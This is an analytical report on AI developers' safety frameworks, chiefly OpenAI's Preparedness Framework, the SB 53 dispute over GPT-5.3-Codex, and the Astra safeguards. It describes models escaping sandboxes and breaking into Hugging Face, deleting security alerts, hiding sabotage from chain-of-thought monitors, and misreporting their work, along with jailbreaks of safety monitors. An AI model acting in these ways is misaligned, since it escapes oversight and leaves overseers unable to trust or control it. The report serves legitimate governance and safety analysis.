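| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without people |
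| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

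A model rated High makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI hadn't yet specified those safeguards, and until it did, the framework required it to halt further development of any model that reached Critical.

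The framework addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but the framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, criticizes the safeguards sections for generally not specifying a level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

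Before a release, staff write a Capabilities Report on the test results. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to severe harm with the measures against it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews both and recommends releasing the model, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members. He or his designee also makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation, though the board can reverse it.

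### When a rival takes fewer precautions

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's.

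The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of a less careful competitor. Suppose Heron's developer had adopted this clause, and a rival began selling a similar model protected only by refusal training. Heron's developer could then replace its classifiers with something slightly better than refusal training if it could argue that the total danger had hardly changed, which is easier to argue once the rival's model is on sale.

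The Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework's conditions on adjustments, including public acknowledgement, don't expressly apply to this judgement, so competitors can influence it less visibly than they could through an adjustment. OpenAI did not invoke the adjustment clause in its account of GPT-5.3-Codex.

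### A High rating without proof

In November 2025, months before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below the High threshold for cyber capability but expected models to cross it "in the near future". Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, says the company treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that it had. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman was less careful on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

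OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each took three skills. It used one test for each:

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Professional-level hacking puzzles | Same as its predecessor | Same |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench: find and exploit real flaws in web applications | 90% | 87% |
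| Running a whole operation | Cyber Range: 15 attacks on simulated networks | 80% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. Its predecessor had fallen short on consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to measure. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the improvement from 87% to 90% is about three more successes in 102 attempts. If the rating depended on this test, a little luck could have changed it. The improvement on Cyber Range was much larger, but a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries, which is weak evidence of consistency.

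OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. One of these, Cyber Range, lacks the defenders and monitoring that would protect a hardened network. Irregular, a security company, also tried the model on multi-stage attacks with more realistic constraints, and it solved none of them. Because the evidence was mixed, it was reasonable for OpenAI to activate the safeguards as a precaution.

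### Four requirements for a High cyber model

The framework lists four measures for a model that is High in cybersecurity. The system card describes what OpenAI did about each:

| What the framework calls for | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Security controls that meet its High standard | Access controls, hardened systems, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring, with no test results |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Safety training, automated monitoring, action against accounts, and identity checks |
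| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | Monitoring after the fact, plus work on better tests and safeguards |
| Contributions to better policies and tools for cyberdefence | A programme for trusted defenders, and a free security tool for some open-source projects |

The safeguards against misuse received the most testing. OpenAI trained the model to help with ordinary security work but withhold operational guidance for attacks. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model, the Safety Reasoner, rates how dangerous they are. OpenAI can then send risky requests to a less capable model, or restrict or ban the user's account. Any logged-in user gets the advanced capabilities by default, but people who often use them for high-risk work must verify their identity. Anthropic was much stricter two months later, when it limited Mythos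 Preview to selected organisations.

On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the Safety Reasoner caught 77.8% of the dangerous prompts and 88.8% of the dangerous answers. Only about a quarter of the answers it flagged were dangerous, and OpenAI acknowledges that reviewing the false alarms could delay the discovery of real attackers.

Red-teamers then spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor on earlier Codex models and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI took this as evidence that getting past the monitor takes a lot of effort, and decided that the jailbreaks needn't delay the release. But the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours. It got prohibited answers to about 78% of the requests in a test set, with up to 200 tries at each.

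OpenAI gave three main reasons for accepting the remaining risk: new universal jailbreaks would be hard to find, its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and it could fix publicly known ones quickly. The Institute's result weakens the first reason. The second may still hold, since someone who repeats a prohibited request 200 times gives the company many chances to notice. The Safety Advisory Group relied on a fuller, unpublished internal report when it judged the safeguards sufficient.

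### The safeguard in dispute

The third requirement concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model that is good at hacking could break out of its test environment or disable the systems that monitor it. The framework therefore calls for safeguards on OpenAI's own large-scale use of such a model, as well as safeguards against outside users.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months. The company conceded that the monitors couldn't prevent harm in the way a Safeguards Report on internal deployment would require, because they reviewed actions after they happened. It still took the monitoring results as a sign that the model had a low propensity for misalignment.

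In a note in the system card, OpenAI explained why it thought it could proceed anyway. It had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of any High cyber model, but OpenAI had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy. The company defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

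The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, rejected this explanation. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's allegation on 10 February. The group claimed that the High rating had triggered the requirement, that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before deployment, and that it had therefore broken a commitment SB 53 made binding. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the framework's meaning was clear.

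OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

### Two readings of one table

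The dispute is about how to read two columns of the framework's main table together. The safeguards column calls for misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. In the column beside it, which describes the risks that a High cyber model creates, OpenAI warns that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass technical safeguards could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

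| | A High cyber rating is enough | The model must also have long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds this view | The Midas Project | OpenAI |
| Supporting text | The safeguards column, which has no autonomy condition | "In conjunction with", in the risk column |
| Role of autonomy | OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing that the model lacks it | The requirement doesn't begin until the model has it |
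| Main weakness | It may demand safeguards against a danger the model doesn't pose | It gives OpenAI little reason to list a lack of autonomy among the ways to meet the requirement |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI broke its framework, if its internal use was large-scale | OpenAI complied, if the model lacked long-range autonomy |

OpenAI's reading fits the table's purpose. Under the framework, staff should first work out how a harm could come about, then choose safeguards. A model that can't act alone for long may be unable to carry out the sabotage that the misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent. The column is also headed "guidelines", which suggests some room for judgement.

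But an appendix to the framework fits OpenAI's reading less well than the Midas Project's, under which the safeguards are required unless OpenAI shows that the model lacks autonomy. The appendix lists claims that a company can establish to show that it has dealt with misalignment risk, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". Of the three tracked categories, only cybersecurity requires the appendix's safeguards at the High level. If that requirement applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy, OpenAI could hardly ever use the first claim to meet it.

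A passage elsewhere in the framework calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report on any model rated High or Critical in any tracked category. Read literally, this would support the Midas Project, but it would also have applied to the models OpenAI already treated as High in biology. The passage appears under "potential response" in the entry on long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it covers only models capable of long-range autonomy.

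### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it still had to decide whether the model met the second condition. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench.

The system card gives mixed evidence of the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI thought the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model triggered security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the task. OpenAI hadn't intended that route. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it failed three Cyber Range scenarios and all of Irregular's more realistic ones.

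The two conditions also overlap, though they aren't identical. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model could automate a cyber operation from end to end, and it gives a cyberattack carried out without human direction as an example of long-range autonomy. A model might automate a short, simple operation without having much long-range autonomy, but it is hard to see how OpenAI could be confident that this model lacked long-range autonomy when it couldn't rule out end-to-end automation.

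OpenAI had in effect used two burdens of proof, applying cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out the capability but omitting autonomy safeguards because that capability hadn't been demonstrated. The Midas Project made a similar objection, arguing that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy when a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely acted covertly but was better at sabotaging AI research in a simple simulated setting than any model Apollo had tested before. Apollo warned that such gains could reduce confidence in safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument that the model lacked long-range autonomy is partly an argument of this kind.

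### When the wording becomes a legal question

Before SB 53, critics could have accused OpenAI of violating its framework, and the company could have replied that they had misread it. Because the Act requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, a judge might now have to decide who is right.

If a High cyber rating was enough, the state would have a fairly simple case, because OpenAI had treated the model as High and had conceded that its internal monitoring was inadequate for a Safeguards Report. The state would still have to show that internal use was large-scale and that OpenAI's other measures, such as training and sandboxing, weren't sufficient. If long-range autonomy was also necessary, a judge would have to decide whether the model had an ability that OpenAI couldn't measure reliably, and what OpenAI should have done when it was unsure.

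SB 53's good-faith exception might cover OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but it protects only statements, and the duty to comply is separate.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by rewriting the sentence before the release. The Act would have let the company add "only if the model also has long-range autonomy", provided it published the change and, if the change was material, justified it. Critics could still have objected to the weaker promise, but OpenAI would have had a much stronger legal defence. Instead, it used GPT-5.3-Codex's system card to explain what the original sentence had meant. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of developers.

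Heron's developer could face the same problem. Suppose it promises in its framework to use classifiers if uplift exceeds 25 points, but the column describing the danger mentions novices "with access to a laboratory". After an unfavourable result, the developer could claim it had meant to promise classifiers only if many novices had laboratories. To prevent this, it should put every condition in the promise itself and specify what happens when it can't tell whether a condition is met.

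### What changed after February

The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May as its framework under SB 53, doesn't contain the disputed requirement for High cyber models. It has tiers for loss of control, but OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. OpenAI also says that this framework and the older one together describe its practices, so someone could argue that the older one still has some legal weight. The new framework presumably wouldn't excuse an earlier violation.

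The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already rated High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had operated independently for days, which seems to meet the autonomy condition. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

On those facts, OpenAI's own reading seems to call for misalignment safeguards if it was using the models internally on a large scale. The company could reply that testing a model isn't deploying it. The legal position had also changed since February, when the watchdog treated the Preparedness Framework as binding but OpenAI denied that the condition for those safeguards had been met. By July, the condition seemed to have been met, but the document that OpenAI designates as binding under SB 53 no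 longer contained the promise.

OpenAI said in February that future versions of the Preparedness Framework would state its intended meaning more explicitly. In August it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. It has also introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. These measures address the kind of risk at issue in February. Whether the monitoring would satisfy the old requirement depends largely on whether it can stop a harmful action in time, which the February system couldn't do.

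## GPT-6 Astra: safeguards for the Critical cyber rating

When OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in February 2026, its Preparedness Framework listed the safeguards that a High model needed. In August, the company found that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached Critical, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The framework did not specify most of the safeguards for Critical, and it required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified them. OpenAI therefore designed the safeguards while it was still assessing the model, and released Astra less than four weeks later.

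### 7 August: a threshold OpenAI could not rule out

A few days of internal tests provided the first evidence, showing large gains in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software with little supervision. After experts also assessed the model, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), without publishing any scores.

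As with the High rating in February, OpenAI activated safeguards as a precaution. The immediate safeguards all applied to development. The company isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. Automated monitors checked every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and could call for a security response to interrupt it. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new security requirements, and planned for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

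Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also told the White House about the delay. Axios thought this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

OpenAI didn't halt all work on Astra, because work that met the new controls could continue. That fits the framework if writing down a set of controls was enough to specify the Critical safeguards, or if a halt was required only once a Critical rating was confirmed. Fortune (2026) describes the commitment as a pause to give the company time to work out further mitigations. By that description, OpenAI served the rule's purpose, but it also decided for itself when it had enough mitigations to resume.

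### 18 August: the training pause

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the report. The company cited the preliminary evidence about Astra and a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra wasn't involved, but the incident exposed weaknesses in how the company trained and tested its models.

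OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. But two weeks later, the company said the pause followed the incident and served to harden its training systems. An outsider can't tell how much of the pause resulted from the Critical finding. This matters because an if-then commitment is supposed to produce safeguards before an accident shows that they are missing.

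The new isolation rules require work that runs model-written code to take place in a stronger sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI designed the network barriers so that one compromised program couldn't by itself reach the internet or other internal networks. It set the strictest controls for Astra and other cyber-related work, but much of that work did not yet meet them.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, the requirement had covered every use of tools since 7 August. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators.

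OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore continue for about an hour, which is a long time if it can run an attack by itself. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

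The same day, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios.

### 1 September: the evidence for the rating

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws.

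Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened an HTML file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results are impressive, but it isn't obvious how they meet the threshold. A model can reach it in either of two ways. The first is to produce working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's summary of the rating closely follows this condition, yet the published evidence covers only a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. The second is to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. The browser attack might qualify, but OpenAI didn't say in *Path to Astra* whether the strategy was new or how much direction the experts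 gave. The company may have had more evidence, and few people would complain that it was too cautious. But a developer that wanted to avoid the rating could have accepted the same results and argued that three systems aren't "many" and that the attacks followed known strategies.

### What protected Astra in development and at release

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A person could misuse it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second could also happen inside the company, so it requires safeguards long before release.

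| Danger | Safeguards during development | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or misuses the model | Encrypted copies of the model and tighter access controls | Refusal training, classifiers, stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts, and advanced cyber functions for selected testers only |
| The model takes unauthorised actions | Isolation, monitoring of all tool use, alignment tests it must pass before internal use, and an initial period of restricted internal use | Alignment training, and monitoring of all tool use that can stop a task automatically |

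OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. It offered the public a more restricted version than it gave to selected partners, as Anthropic had done with Fable and Mythos. A small group of testers got Astra's advanced cyber functions first, and wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra didn't refuse about one request in twelve, which left the classifiers to catch those. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company designed the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models. But half of those prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so the improvement isn't just memorisation.

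OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions by giving models very hard hacking tasks and placing tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

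The release safeguards also depend on a monitor that Astra has become better at evading. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could hide deliberate underperformance on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. These tests measured what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI's other tests suggest it is less inclined than its predecessor to break safety rules. But the monitor is there in case those other tests are wrong, since a misaligned model would have a reason to hide its misalignment.

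OpenAI judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Path to Astra* does not state a limit on the remaining risk or a score that the safeguards had to reach. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff behind such judgements, in July. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

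### Should the safeguards have been ready earlier?

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for leaving the details open. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which it published in July, describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A list of safeguards written in 2025 might have omitted that monitoring or relied too much on sandboxes, which the Hugging Face incident showed were not enough on their own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes research vice president Amelia Glaese as saying that OpenAI's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

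The main objection is that OpenAI set the standard after it had seen the model, with a launch pending. It concluded that the safeguards were good enough only 25 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. Since OpenAI hadn't published a target beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether Astra passed easily or whether the company settled for what it could build in time. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to finish, because it sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

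OpenAI could have set the required results in advance and left the methods open, as Heron's developer would with its sixty-day target. For instance, it could have promised in 2025 that staff would be able to stop a Critical model within a certain time after its first suspicious action. It adopted time limits of roughly this kind in August 2026. A limit set in 2025 might have been wrong, but the company would have had to explain publicly why it was changing the limit.

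### GPT-6.1 Astra: a failed test and no release

Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, because of a bad test result. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas, in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by proceeding without permission and at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

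The company could have tried to release the less honest model with tighter monitoring, but that would have meant relying more heavily on a safeguard that Astra could sometimes evade. The company had already said that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment".

None of the framework's capability thresholds required OpenAI to cancel the release, because misalignment isn't one of the three categories the framework tracks. The case shows that OpenAI will sometimes let an alignment test stop a release, but not how bad the result has to be. Jain compared GPT-6.1 with its predecessor, which is a weak test if the predecessor was itself poorly aligned.

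According to Mowshowitz, chief executive Sam Altman treated the decision as normal business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that misreports its work is a poor product as well as a safety problem, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

### 28 September: safety cases for training

OpenAI also began moving the safety argument to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make such a case as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

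The documentation would cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the recommendations:

- People and AI agents check the training tasks for faults that would reward cheating.
- The developer tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets levels at which this blocks progress.
- Automated graders don't see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its reasoning.
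- The developer keeps records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter.

If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. This is stricter than the August rule, which depended on staff to decide whether to pause.

The guidelines also change who can stop a run. According to 卜 (Bu) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member must first look for weaknesses in the safety case and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. A senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run at once.

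The vetoes could matter more than the documents. The 2025 framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or his designee. Three vetoes make it harder for one executive to push a run through, although all three people work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He wants the company to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. He thinks full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

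The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them.

### An early test of the new controls

The August controls were tested on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had built its network barriers to prevent this. But its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

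OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July incident through the expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system already knowing what had happened in July, so the September breach is better evidence of how the monitoring performs against a new incident.

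Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, makes it possible to act on an early alert by stopping a research workload from producing further model output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own off switch. Earlier, in February, the company's internal monitors only reviewed actions after they happened.

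### November: staged reviews and outside assessors

OpenAI's 18 November policy divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment during research, so it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

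Once employees use a model for practical work, it may need access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Each review assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

This sequence suits a model like Astra, which could do serious damage before any customer had used it. It also makes the alignment tests very important, because a model that performs well in them gets access to more systems. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. That wording lets the company choose which decisions get the extra scrutiny.

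Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
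| Goodfire | Analyse models during training runs to find faults and alignment problems |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

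These assessments could test claims that readers of the Astra system card had to take on trust, such as whether the monitors would detect a model trying to subvert its safeguards. They begin more than two months after Astra's release, so they can inform decisions about later models but not the decision to launch Astra.

### The missing framework

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its new Preparedness Framework by early December, more than three months after announcing the rewrite. eWeek asked in August whether the next version would make the emergency safeguards permanent. For now, the most detailed accounts of OpenAI's safeguards for a Critical model are in blog posts and a system card.

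The safeguards are probably easier to drop because the framework OpenAI published in May under SB 53 attaches no specific safeguards to its highest cyber tier. California might struggle to show a violation if the company stopped requiring 30-minute alerts or vetoes over training runs.

OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, says that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each one. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which had become harder with Astra.

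The two executives would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

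## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: early alerts, risk tiers and numerical limits

OpenAI decided on its safeguards for a Critical model only after Astra appeared to have reached that level. Under its written policy, Google DeepMind may also wait until a model has become dangerous to choose specific safeguards, and it relies on an early alert to give it time. Meta instead attached a release decision to each tier of risk, and xAI set numerical limits on how its finished system could behave. All three companies revised their frameworks in 2026, and xAI's new version no longer contains those limits.

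### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability thresholds called critical capability levels. To set one, staff trace the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identify the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. For misuse, they measure uplift against a world without generative AI, so rivals' models don't count towards the baseline. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, was still the newest listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page in late July.

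A model could pass a critical level between two rounds of testing, so Google sets an alert threshold below that level. Suppose Heron's developer sets the critical level at 25 points of uplift and expects Heron to improve by up to 10 points before the next full assessment. It would set the alert at 15. Heron's measured uplift of 15 points would then trigger the alert, even though the study couldn't show whether Heron had reached 25.

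After an alert, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and write a response plan. Most plans apply safeguards, which can then be in place before the model reaches that level. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold that the model has just reached.

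Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns CBRN weapons, and the other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second level when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This definition errs on the side of caution because uncertainty is enough to reach the level, and Google doesn't word its critical levels that way.

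### Security levels and the deployment review

Google recommends a security level for each critical capability level, based on RAND's scale. Google added level 2+, which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

| What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm from CBRN weapons | Level 2+ |
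| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe expected harm | Level 2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe expected harm (exploratory) | Level 2+ |
| Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Level 3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The second row is a compromise. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but thinks defenders could adapt and that stronger security would slow innovation too much.

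These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Google can proceed without meeting them. It may decide that its security is adequate because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI has a similar clause but, unlike Google, must publicly acknowledge using it.

Google staff choose safeguards against misuse for each model, such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification, rather than applying a fixed list. They then test the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case. Before an external release, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. Google doesn't name that body or define "acceptable".

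Reviewers may also consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can treat its own release as adding little risk. This can make Gemini easier to release once it reaches a critical level, though rivals' models don't affect whether it has reached one.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis by Frontier Risk, considers the update an improvement overall, particularly the tracked levels and Level 2+. It finds the new governance section thin and says Google still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The governance section is one paragraph long and says Google has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities, but not who holds them.

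### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cyber alert

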